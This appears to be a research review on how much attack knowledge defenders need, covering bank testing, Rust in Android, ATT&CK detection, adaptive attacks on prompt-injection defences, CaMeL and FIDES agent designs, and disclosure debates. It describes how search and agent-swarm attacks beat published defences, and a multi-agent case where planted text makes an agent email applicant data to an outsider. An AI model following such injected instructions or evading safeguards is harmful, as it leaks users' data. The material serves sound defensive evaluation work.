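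Banks can have good reason to repair flaws slowly. An official at the Eurofi seminar said that 38% of the major incidents banks report relate to changes in their own IT. Installing a patch is such a change, so a bank might reasonably test it first, even though the known flaw stays open during testing.

There was a good deal of support for threat-led testing at the same seminar. An official said Denmark's tests, which began in 2019, had improved the financial sector's technical, organisational and strategic resilience, but the summary gives no measurements. The officials may well be right, since they see confidential results. But the Danish banks volunteered for testing, so they may also have been keener than others to improve.

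### Android's move to memory-safe languages

Google has taken the other approach with Android, its phone operating system. Since 2019 it has written more and more of the system's new code in languages that prevent memory errors, including Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors made up more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

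Ordinary Rust prevents buffer overflows by checking each position in a list before writing to it and stopping the program if the position is outside the list. Another common memory error is to keep using a block of memory after the program has released it and reused it for something else. Rust's compiler tracks which part of the program owns each block and rejects code that contains this error. The programmer sees an error message and can fix the code without knowing how an attacker could have exploited it.

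Vander Stoep estimates that Android's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. The roughly 5 million lines of Rust have had one, which Google fixed before release, for a rate of 0.2 per million. A rate based on one case is uncertain. If flaws occur independently, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million, but the older code's rate would still be about 900 times higher. A more serious problem is that researchers have had many years to search the C and C++ code, much longer than they have had for the Rust, so the gap may narrow as they keep looking.

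The fall from 70% to 20% is also weaker evidence than it seems. These percentages are shares of all vulnerabilities, so they would fall if other kinds became more common. Google was also improving other protections over the same period, and all of these figures come from a Google team that promotes Rust. But the explanation is well understood, and it agrees with the results of the Build It, Break It, Fix It contests, in which teams using memory-safe languages had far fewer security flaws.

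Writing safer code did not slow the programmers down. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Many engineers worked in both languages, so differences in skill probably don't explain all of this, but the engineers may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it.

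About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly. Programmers who write these blocks need to know more, and Google is preparing a course for them. The course teaches how to tell whether unsafe code is sound, and Vander Stoep does not mention practice at exploiting it.

The one Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in an image-reading program. Android surrounds some blocks of memory with memory that the program cannot access, so the overflow would have crashed the program before an attacker could exploit it. The engineers who designed this protection to hinder attackers had to think about how attackers use overflows, but most programmers who benefit from it do not have to.

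### How exploitation research influenced that choice

Some programming languages checked array bounds in the 1960s, long before overflows became a common method of attack, because programmers wanted to catch their own mistakes. Google could also have justified using Rust solely because fewer code changes had to be rolled back. So nobody needed exploitation research to invent memory-safe languages, and a company might adopt one without it.

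But research into exploits helped Google decide that memory errors deserved so much effort. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*, which sets out the official reasons, says that these errors have been the largest source of Android's vulnerabilities since its first release. Researchers had to find those flaws before anyone could count them. *Memory safety* also compares Android with Chrome and Microsoft products, and refers to tracking by Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers.

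Counting flaws cannot show which ones matter most. Vander Stoep calls memory errors "uniquely powerful" because attackers can combine several of them to get past other defences, including those designed to stop memory exploits. That judgement comes from people who have built or closely studied such combinations. Without it, a manager might have treated memory errors as no more urgent than the same number of other errors.

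Knowledge of attacks also helps engineers decide which code to rewrite first. Chrome's engineers have replaced the code that reads images, fonts and other data from websites, which is where untrusted input enters the browser. Google is also moving firmware to Rust, because firmware has extensive control over the device and many other protections don't work there. A few people who understand attacks can make these choices for thousands of programmers.

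This evidence supports a need for offensive knowledge in the field and in a company's security team. Google's published reasons do not establish how much the exploit research added to the count of flaws, since both supported the same conclusion. The change of language also does not help with the remaining 80% of Android's vulnerabilities. A Rust program can still give Carol access that Alice has withdrawn, as programs in the contest did.

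### Catalogues of attacker behaviour

Detection teams have to recognise attacks that get past preventive defences. Many use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers have done in real break-ins. It groups attackers' techniques under the tactics they serve, such as stealing passwords. An entry for a technique typically describes it, names groups that have used it and suggests how to detect or prevent it.

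A team might start with the techniques its most likely attackers use and check whether the organisation's logs would record each one. It then writes and tests a rule that raises an alert when signs of a technique appear, and notes any technique it cannot yet detect. The catalogue also gives teams common names for what they see. CISA used it to label each step of its two 2026 tests and compare how well the defenders detected those steps, and the Bank of England first used it in its 2025 report.

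ATT&CK is a good source on what attackers do, but it does not cover what is normal in a particular network. In an invented example, a network records a million events a day, ten of them malicious. A detection rule flags nine of the ten, along with 0.1% of the harmless events. Analysts then get nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Catching the tenth malicious event would hardly change that ratio. If someone who knows the network can cut the 0.1% to 0.01%, about one alert in twelve is real, and the team has a reasonable chance of investigating them all.

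Lindh (2014), a security specialist writing in *Virus Bulletin*, recommends sending defenders on courses in penetration testing or exploit development. He describes logging in to a new monitoring product and finding 12,000 "security events", which mean nothing to someone who doesn't know what to look for. His argument is plausible, because someone who has moved through a network as an attacker will know which traces are hard to avoid leaving. But Lindh offers no data, and the visible difference between CISA's two organisations was in knowledge of normal activity and authority to act. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that the agency put as much weight on processes, communication and organisation as on tools.

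Software can run some attacks for a detection team, so an analyst can check whether an alert appears without being able to build the attack. After CISA described its 2023 test, the security company AttackIQ released templates based on the red team's techniques. Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory AA24-193A* (2024) is AttackIQ's own announcement, so it is evidence that the product exists, but not that it improves detection.

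However, the templates are a static set of attacks. Buuri tells testers that they are more likely to be detected if they rely on standard tools with little tailoring, so a defender who detects only standard tools may miss a tailored attack. The water utility recognised one of the red team's tools by the name it sent with its requests, which an attacker could change. It also noticed an unusual volume of requests, which is harder to disguise if the attacker wants a lot of data quickly. An analyst could learn the difference between these two signs from a colleague or a good explanation, but marking the technique as "covered" on a checklist would hide it.

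Reading ATT&CK can therefore replace hands-on knowledge for much of an analyst's everyday work, especially with tools that replay known attacks. But someone with hands-on knowledge still has to test whether a detection rule works when the attacker does something slightly different. A bank that goes through a TIBER-EU test has such a person for 12 weeks, and its analysts can ask questions during the replay of the test.

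### What different defenders need to know

The records support different requirements for different defensive tasks.

| Task | Offensive knowledge that the records support | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and access control | Little; protective rules prevent most of the reported failures | Testers report failures, not how trained and untrained administrators compare |
| Design | Little for most programmers; more for those who choose what to make safe | Google's own figures, with other protections changing at the same time |
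| Testing | Hands-on knowledge, at least for realistic attacks on a whole organisation | Regulators require it but publish no comparison with less skilled testers |
| Detection | An understanding of techniques, with access to someone who can vary them | Two organisations, an opinion piece and a vendor's announcement |
| Incident response | An understanding of what intruders do, and practice under attack | Officials' judgements and descriptions of exercises |

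Access control is the clearest example of a rule that works without any skill at attack. In CISA's 2022 test, the defenders detected nothing, but requests for a second proof of identity still kept the red team out of one sensitive system. Whoever switched on that protection did not have to recognise an attack. Similarly, a patch for the Windows flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry outbreak was already available, and it protected administrators who had installed it from that exploit.

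Deciding which patch to install first takes more knowledge of attacks, but administrators can rely on public lists of flaws that attackers are already using. Access control needs little offensive knowledge, though helpdesk staff are a partial exception. Criminals have phoned them posing as employees and persuaded them to reset passwords. A strict procedure for checking callers would stop many of these attempts, but staff who know about the trick are more likely to follow the procedure when a caller sounds upset and in a hurry.

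Incident responders have to decide when an intruder has gone. The water utility's staff investigated the affected computers with the engineering team and reinstalled the software on them before returning them to users. That was good work, but the testers later reached the cloud accounts through the connection between the utility's network and its cloud services. A responder who understood how intruders use such connections would know to check there. Responders could learn this from CISA's account of the test.

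Responders can also practise without attacking anyone. Seker (2019), in *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)*, describes Locked Shields, an annual NATO exercise. In 2017, more than 900 specialists took part, and national teams defended some 3,000 virtual systems against over 2,500 attacks. The defending teams may not attack, and must keep services running for people playing careless users who click on malicious links. Citing Mink, Seker calls offensive training an effective way to learn, but Mink's results do not support so strong a claim. Locked Shields instead gives responders experience of working under attack with limited time, but Seker reports no measurements of how much they improve.

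## Defences for AI systems re-tested by skilled attackers

Regulators that require skilled testers have published no comparison of skilled and less skilled testers. Research on language models comes closer to providing one. Since 2025, several teams have re-tested defences that had stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list, this time attacking with more skill, more computing power or more information.

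### Why passing a static test proves little

As with the login form's home-made filter, a static attack set shows only how well a defence stops the attacks on the list. An attacker can write others and needs only one success. A static test measures the listed attacks' average chance of success, but a defender should worry about the highest chance of success among all the attacks that someone might write. A filter can reduce the average to zero by recognising a phrase that all the listed attacks share, and still let through an attack that omits it.

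An attacker can get past a strong defence through persistence alone. Suppose a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each newly worded attack, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 150 wordings has a 78% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) of at least one success. An adaptive attacker should do better, because they can use each failure as a hint about what to change.

A low score on a static set may not even be due to the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools such as a bank account or a messaging service and reads some data that contains an injection. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the standard injection only 0.3% of the time, so any defence tested on that model would have looked excellent.

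### Adversarial examples, 2017 to 2020

Researchers in image recognition had the same problem some years earlier. They knew that an attacker could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. To make one, the attacker usually calculates a gradient, which shows whether to make each pixel lighter or darker to push the classifier towards the wrong label. The attacker changes each pixel slightly in that direction, then repeats the calculation.

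In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. The next year they and Anish Athalye examined nine new defences and found that seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which attackers usually follow to find inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The classifiers still made mistakes on such inputs. The three researchers estimated the gradient in other ways and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

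By 2020 some designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues nevertheless broke thirteen of these defences, as Ma and colleagues recall. Attacking their own work evidently wasn't enough unless the designers were good at it.

One approach held up better. Throughout training, its designers generated new adversarial examples against the current version of the classifier and trained the classifier on them. This gave real protection, but only against the kinds of change they had used. They needed a strong attack to build the defence, but a gradient attack is a short program that anyone can run once somebody has written it.

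Attacks on language models have been harder to automate in this way. A pixel can be changed slightly but a word can't, so gradient methods are slow and unreliable on text. People who write attacks by trial and error have often done better than programs, including in games such as Tensor Trust.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

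Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, adds markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Three more retrain the model on examples of attacks, and four use a filter, usually a small model trained to recognise injections. The last two rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. One of these, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool calls again, the outside text probably caused them.

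The researchers repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the most promising attempts to produce the next batch. For each defence, they chose whichever of four kinds of method they thought most likely to work: gradients, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success), search (in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts) or human attackers.

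On static attacks, they measured success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Their search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The results depended on the underlying model, however, as these figures from 80 AgentDojo cases show:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
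|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether a defence worked on that model. The search attack could, and its results suggest that spotlighting did little for Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave GPT-5 Mini some real protection. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would have overcome this protection too, but they did not test it. PIGuard resisted the search better than most defences, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

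People also broke the defences when the team held a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. The success rate again varied with the model. Against spotlighting, 43.7% of submissions succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fewer than 1% on GPT-5 Mini, but each challenge had at least one successful participant.

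### What skill, computing power and access each contributed

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. Participants together beat all 29, while the search beat 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This gap doesn't clearly show greater human skill, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and only one had to succeed. If 200 people each had a 2% chance, at least one of them would succeed 98% of the time.

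Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So a good attacker was slightly better than the search, but being human was not an advantage in itself.

Computing power mattered less than the researchers' large budget might suggest. Successful searches typically took 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Reinforcement learning used much more computing power because it required training a model over many sessions.

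The team also tested how much inside information helps an attacker, using the MELON defence on Llama 3.3. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model was told nothing about the defence, and 95% when it had full details. Keeping the method secret would therefore help a designer only a little, as Kerckhoffs would have expected.

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker far less to work with. Their program, AutoDojo, makes six attempts to improve an injection, and is given only the success rate of each version. It is not told which defence it faces, although its instructions describe the general types. On GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, it raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate reached only 4.6%. An attacker with few resources can therefore get past a filter that scores perfectly on a static test set, but may have to try many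 times.

The best comparison of attacker skill with query budget comes from Google DeepMind. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 AI agents as attackers, which worked in pairs and shared notes. The study changed the model behind the attackers while keeping the number of queries the same. With 150 queries per scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of 100 scenarios when the attackers ran on the same model, but in only 34% when they ran on the much more capable Gemini 4 Argon.

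Attackers also succeeded more often with more queries. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks by another copy of itself in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and 66% after the full 320. The three weaker Gemini models never beat it within 150 queries. A company that tested Argon only with those models might have concluded that prompt injection was no longer a problem.

Kurakin and colleagues also varied what the attacking agents could learn from earlier attacks. In some runs, they received a list of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model. In others, they started without a list but could record their own successes from one scenario to the next. The target was always Gemini 3.8 Flash.

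| Attacking model | No strategies | Prepared list | Own successes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% resisted | 73% resisted | 61% resisted |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% resisted | 34% resisted | 5% resisted |

The prepared list helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to the stronger one, which gained a great deal from its own experience. This resembles the difference between reading about attacks and practising them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the agents' own notes were about the model they were attacking, while the prepared list was about an older one.

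These success rates overstate the danger to Google's customers. The researchers had switched off the defences that surround Gemini in its products, and they asked for harmless actions, such as recording a blood pressure reading, so that the target would not refuse them as harmful. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, a published attack tool succeeded in 2 of 80 cases, and a version of the researchers' own attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 with only 25 queries.

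Successful attacks also go out of date. Fewer than 1% of the attacks written for an earlier public contest work against some recent Gemini and Claude models. Those attacks become another static test set once they have been recorded and developers have trained models to resist them.

### Whose skill was missing

On this evidence, the evaluator, who decides whether a defence works, needs attack skill most. The designers of most of the 12 defences had evaluated them themselves, using static attacks or general-purpose programs that nobody had adapted to the defence. Their numbers may have been accurate, but these tests were much easier to pass than the one readers cared about, which was whether the defence would withstand a skilled attacker who adapted to it.

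It is less clear whether designers need the same skill. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, because they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. They also ask designers to make a defence easy for other people to attack, which would let someone else supply the skill.

Experience in attacking defences did not guarantee the ability to design a good one. David Wagner, who had helped break the image defences in 2017 and 2018, also helped design StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train a model to keep instructions separate from data. The new attacks beat StruQ in every case tested and MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases. Chawin Sitawarin, who had also worked on StruQ, was on the team that broke it.

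An operator, such as a recruiter who buys a system to score CVs, has less need to carry out attacks. The recruiter mainly needs to ask the vendor who attacked the product in testing, what they knew about it, how many attempts they made and which model it was running on. The vendor does not answer these questions by saying only that the product blocked a standard list of attacks.

Operators could also run AutoDojo, which is free to download, but someone has to interpret the results. In one of Nasr's experiments, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a piece of text many times, which gave no information about the defence, so the team checked all the successful attacks by hand. A tool can supply much of the skill needed to produce attacks, but an evaluator who doesn't understand those attacks may still end up with a misleading score.

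### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The 12 defences all try to prevent the model from being deceived, or to detect when it has been. David C favours the alternative, which is to limit what a deceived model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

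Their simplest pattern is an agent that can only choose from a fixed list of actions. A customer service bot, for example, might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or to the password page. The agent never reads the results of its actions, so text in those results cannot influence it.

The recruiter's system has to read CVs, so it needs a different pattern. A separate copy of the model could read each CV and return only a numeric score, and ordinary code could then sort the scores. A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV might still raise their own score, but could not lower anyone else's or make the system send an email.

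CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, applies the principle to agents that do more varied work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models. The planning model sees the user's request but never any outside data, and writes a program to carry out the request. The second model reads outside data but has no tools. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss, the planning model writes a program that reads the calendar, asks the second model to tidy up the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks that origin against security rules before every tool call.

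CaMeL is secure by construction against injected actions, but not against false information. An attacker who plants an instruction in the calendar can change what the email says, but cannot add a recipient or another step, because the program existed before either model could read the instruction. The parameterised query protects the login form in the same way, by fixing the command before the data arrives.

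Microsoft's system, FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) introduced, puts labels on data instead. A label records whether the data is trustworthy and who may read it, and anything the agent derives from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent answering Alex's email. It has read one message that only Alex and Priya may see, and another that only Alex and Marco may see. The permitted readers of a reply based on both are

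{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent cannot send it to Marco without asking Alex. The rule works whether an attacker caused the mistake or the model made it unaided, and nobody has to recognise an attack.

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or similar designs, because the attacks were certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Their result of over 90% therefore does not apply to this approach. Ma and colleagues included CaMeL and found it the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested.

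### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL also reduced the agent's usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models Ma tested. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carry out together. With CaMeL on each agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points, so stronger models may lose less usefulness under CaMeL's restrictions.

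Much of the loss comes from having to plan before seeing the data. The planning model needs the form of a tool's output specified in advance, and it cannot revise the plan if the output is unexpected. Planning in advance is especially hard for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for everything the screen might show, such as a cookie notice or a login page. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models.

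Some requests don't fit the approach at all. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the list has to determine the agent's actions, so an attacker who can edit the list can add an action. Filters are also weakest on these requests. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo got past the PIGuard filter in 54.2% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 17.3% where the user specified everything.

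Less drastic restrictions let agents complete more of their ordinary tasks. Progent limits an agent to the tool calls that the user's request seems to need, and ROPE allows sensitive details, such as a payee, only if they can be traced to the user. In Ma's tests, each lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. AutoDojo succeeded against them no more than 11% of the time, even on the vaguest requests.

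Companies have cautiously begun to offer these designs. In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its software for building agents as an experimental feature. GitHub's command-line coding agent also supports it, but users have to switch it on and it does not yet cover every tool. Google's Chrome browser uses a looser version of the idea. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so an attacker cannot address it directly. Google Cloud confirms that Chrome's auto browse feature uses this model. However, the second model's approval is still a judgement, without the guarantee a fixed program would give.

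### Checking a design that limits damage

A reviewer can check CaMeL's main guarantee by reasoning about the design, without attacking it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) goes further and uses formal logic to verify an agent's security rules before the agent runs. But the guarantee covers only what the designers included, and researchers have found several gaps in that coverage.

Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one searched a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinator included it in the summary it passed to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as input from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed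 the applicants' details to an outsider.

Their fix is to send instructions and data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query keeps a database command separate from its data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the fix. Because the attacks were a static set, the 0% result would be weak evidence by itself, but the researchers also argue that the design explains it.

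Finding this flaw required an understanding of how injection works, but perhaps not much practice carrying it out. A careful reviewer could have found it by asking where data turns into an instruction. The researchers also give a short proof that, under mild assumptions, any such group of agents that reads untrusted data has the same weakness. The working attack added evidence that a real model would follow the injected instructions.

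Foerster and colleagues needed more skill to find the gap in their own screen-reading agent. An attacker cannot add a step to the agent's program, but can trick the model that looks at the screen into choosing the wrong branch. For example, the agent might click on an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. The researchers considered two safeguards, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, and developed an attack on each. One attack used gradients, the technique that had defeated the image classifiers, to make small changes to an advertisement's pixels. Few web developers would know how to do this or think to test for it.

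Skilled evaluators also look for the parts of a design that still depend on a model's judgement. Progent enforces its rules with ordinary software, but a language model can update them during a task. Its designers attacked that model and reported that about 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes a later test of the same component by an outside company, LaunchSafe Research.

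Developers can find other gaps without an attacker's help. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that FIDES treats data from unlabelled tools as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label the tool that reads incoming email therefore leaves the agent open to attack by anyone who can send it a message. The remedy is a complete list of the agent's tools, which its developer is better placed to make than a red team.

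Google still tests Chrome's agent by attacking it. Security researchers write the first attacks, language models produce variations on them, and an automated system tries them on the agent through malicious websites built for testing. Chrome's other engineers can see from the attacks' success rate whether a change has made the agent easier to deceive, without writing injections themselves. Parker says Google will also pay outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

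## What defenders do with the attacks they are shown

An evaluator who breaks a defence has to decide how much of the attack to show the defence's owner. Google gives Chrome's engineers a success rate, while a European bank's blue team replays the whole attack with the testers. Giving the owner of an AI system the full text of a successful prompt injection would help with the repair, but the owner could then paste it into somebody else's system. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured how often players of an online game repaired their defences after an attack and how often they copied the attack.

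### The attack history in Tensor Trust

Researchers studying prompt injection released a game called Tensor Trust in 2023. Each player has a virtual bank account guarded by a language model. The player chooses a secret access code and writes an opening and a closing instruction, which should make the model reply "access granted" to the code and to nothing else. To attack, a player picks another account and submits text that the game places between the owner's two instructions. If the model replies with exactly "access granted", the attacker takes up to 10% of the owner's money. Otherwise the owner earns a small reward.

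Owners can open a history of every attack on their account, showing each attack's full text, the model's reply and the money lost. The designers built the history so that players could repair their defences, and also expected them to reuse successful attacks.

Chen and colleagues analysed all 563,349 attacks that the game recorded between June 2023 and February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area.

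To test whether receiving an attack makes players more likely to reuse it, the researchers compared each attack a player received with up to five others that players had sent elsewhere in the previous 24 hours, to accounts with the same language model and a similar balance. The player had never used these other texts and did not receive them in the following two weeks. Simply counting reuse would be misleading, because players who attack a lot also receive a lot of attacks and might come across popular texts anyway.

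| Attack text | Reused on another player within a week |
|---|---|
| Received, and succeeded | 10.0% |
| Received, and revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| Received, near miss | 1.0% |
| Received, and failed | 0.72% |
| Matched text, never received | 0.03% |

The gap between successful attacks and matched texts stayed between 8.8 and 10.0 percentage points when the researchers adjusted for each text's popularity and for differences between the texts. If players had learned the attacks by chatting with their attackers, they should also have picked up their attackers' other texts, but they used those no more often than the matched texts.

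In a near miss, the model's reply began with "access granted" but then added something, such as an offer of further help, so the game counted it as a failure. A research assistant who did not know the study's questions judged that 98% of a sample of these replies at least partly granted access. Players still reused near misses about as rarely as plain failures, so they seem to have copied the attacks that had won money.

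The history gave attackers better material but created hardly any new attackers. Players who were already attacking did most of the copying. Reuse was 0.4 percentage points more common after a successful attack than after a failed one among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, compared with 17.4 points among those who had made at least 50 attacks. Of the 3,244 players who ever attacked someone else, only 77 had received an attack before making their first, and six began with a text they had received.

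Texts that attackers had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the analysis but 23.2% of the successful hijacks (attacks that made the model grant access directly). Hiding the texts would probably not have prevented all of those hijacks, because the same attackers would have tried other texts and sometimes succeeded.

### Repairs after a breach

To study repairs, Chen and colleagues grouped attacks into families of texts similar enough to be edited copies of one another. They then examined 12,531 breaches, counting only the first time each family hijacked each account. The owner came back within a week after 27% of these breaches. Among those cases, 78% of owners changed their defence, usually by rewriting the instructions, and 45% used an attack from the same family against somebody else. These figures add up to 123%, so at least 23% did both. The 45%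 is much higher than the 10.0% in the table because it leaves out absent owners and includes edited copies.

The repairs helped. After an owner changed a defence, attacks from the family that had broken it succeeded less often. The drop was 24.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 13 to 36) relative to any change against other players' defences over the same periods. This comparison accounts for the possibility that an attack might become less effective everywhere as people learn about it. The estimate is based on only 203 breaches.

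Repairs seem to have worked best against the exact text that had caused the breach. The relative fall was 47.4 points for that text and 16.5 points for a looser definition of a family. These estimates come from somewhat different sets of breaches, but the pattern is what one would expect if many players patched the attack they were shown without fixing the general weakness.

It is harder to tell how much the attack text itself contributed. Every player had access to the history, and the game did not record whether an owner opened an entry, so the researchers could not compare players who had read an attack with players who knew only that someone had robbed them. The owners behind the 24.5-point estimate were also experienced attackers. In half of the 203 breaches, the owner had already made at least 443 attacks on other players. Someone who had never attacked might have learned less from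 the same text.

The results also come from a game that permitted and rewarded attacks. A recruiter whose AI CV reader is fooled by an injection has no similar reason to try it on another company, although a criminal with real money at stake might have a stronger one. The game used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant and PaLM 2, which are all very old now. Recent models resist nearly all the attacks written for an earlier contest, so a copied attack may stop being useful sooner than it did in 2023. The game's models also had no tools, so defenders could not respond to a breach by limiting what a deceived agent could do. The results therefore don't predict how often people would copy attacks on current products, or how well they would repair those products.

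### Ranum's case against full disclosure

Software researchers have argued about a similar trade-off for decades. Under "full disclosure", someone who finds a flaw in another company's software publishes the details, and sometimes releases a tool that exploits it. In his 2000 magazine column, Ranum listed five arguments for this practice and answered each.

The first argument was that the details of a flaw teach everyone to avoid similar ones. Ranum replied that most exploited flaws belonged to categories defenders already knew. He conceded that new categories occasionally appear, and Spectre was a later example.

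Supporters also said that publicity forces vendors to fix their products. Ranum thought publicity insulted diligent vendors and had little effect on careless ones. But in 2010, Ashish Arora and three colleagues found that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given time.

Exploit tools were also meant to pressure users into installing patches. Ranum cited a survey in which more than 60% of internet sites were running web servers with documented holes, so users evidently did not respond. Meanwhile, people who did not understand an attack could download the tool and use it within hours. Ranum called them script kiddies, a term he says he coined.

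Ranum also answered the argument that attackers may already know about a flaw, saying that usually only a few do and that publication informs the rest. Another argument was that defenders need attack tools to test their own systems, but Ranum pointed out that a tool can nearly always detect a vulnerability without exploiting it and simply prompt the user to upgrade.

He asked researchers to work with vendors privately instead. Many now do so through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The deadline preserves some of the pressure on vendors that Arora measured.

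### Attacks before and after disclosure

In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş tested the argument about what attackers already know, using records from 11 million computers. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Attackers already knew about these flaws, as supporters of disclosure had said, but Ranum was also right that many more joined in afterwards.

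That rise could come from publishing details, from admitting that a flaw exists, or from both. Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham came closer to separating the two effects in 2015 by comparing fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed through a more limited process. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner and reached more targets, although the total volume of attacks was about the same.

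A flaw in cPanel, software that hosting companies use to manage websites, followed a similar course in 2026. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that one hosting company saw attempts to exploit it from 23 February, 64 days before any public warning. rfxn's *cPanel SessionScribe field notes* describe 17 days of quiet probing in April, then a 72-hour surge of exploitation after the vendor's disclosure. rfxn's *cPanel SessionScribe field notes week 1* record that a security company had published a working demonstration about 27 hours after the vendor privately warned hosting companies. The warning and the demonstration came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed to the surge.

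Even a patch can reveal how to attack the flaw it fixes, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. In July 2026 attackers began exploiting a flaw in WordPress, the website software, roughly 90 minutes after the emergency patch, according to the University of Texas RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Keeping an exploit private does little to delay attackers who can work this quickly.

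### The PHP patches of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 researchers reported several flaws in it, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). A small group of maintainers knew about the problem for two years (Ferreira, 2026, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*). In 2026 a security team called Calif built working exploits with help from AI.

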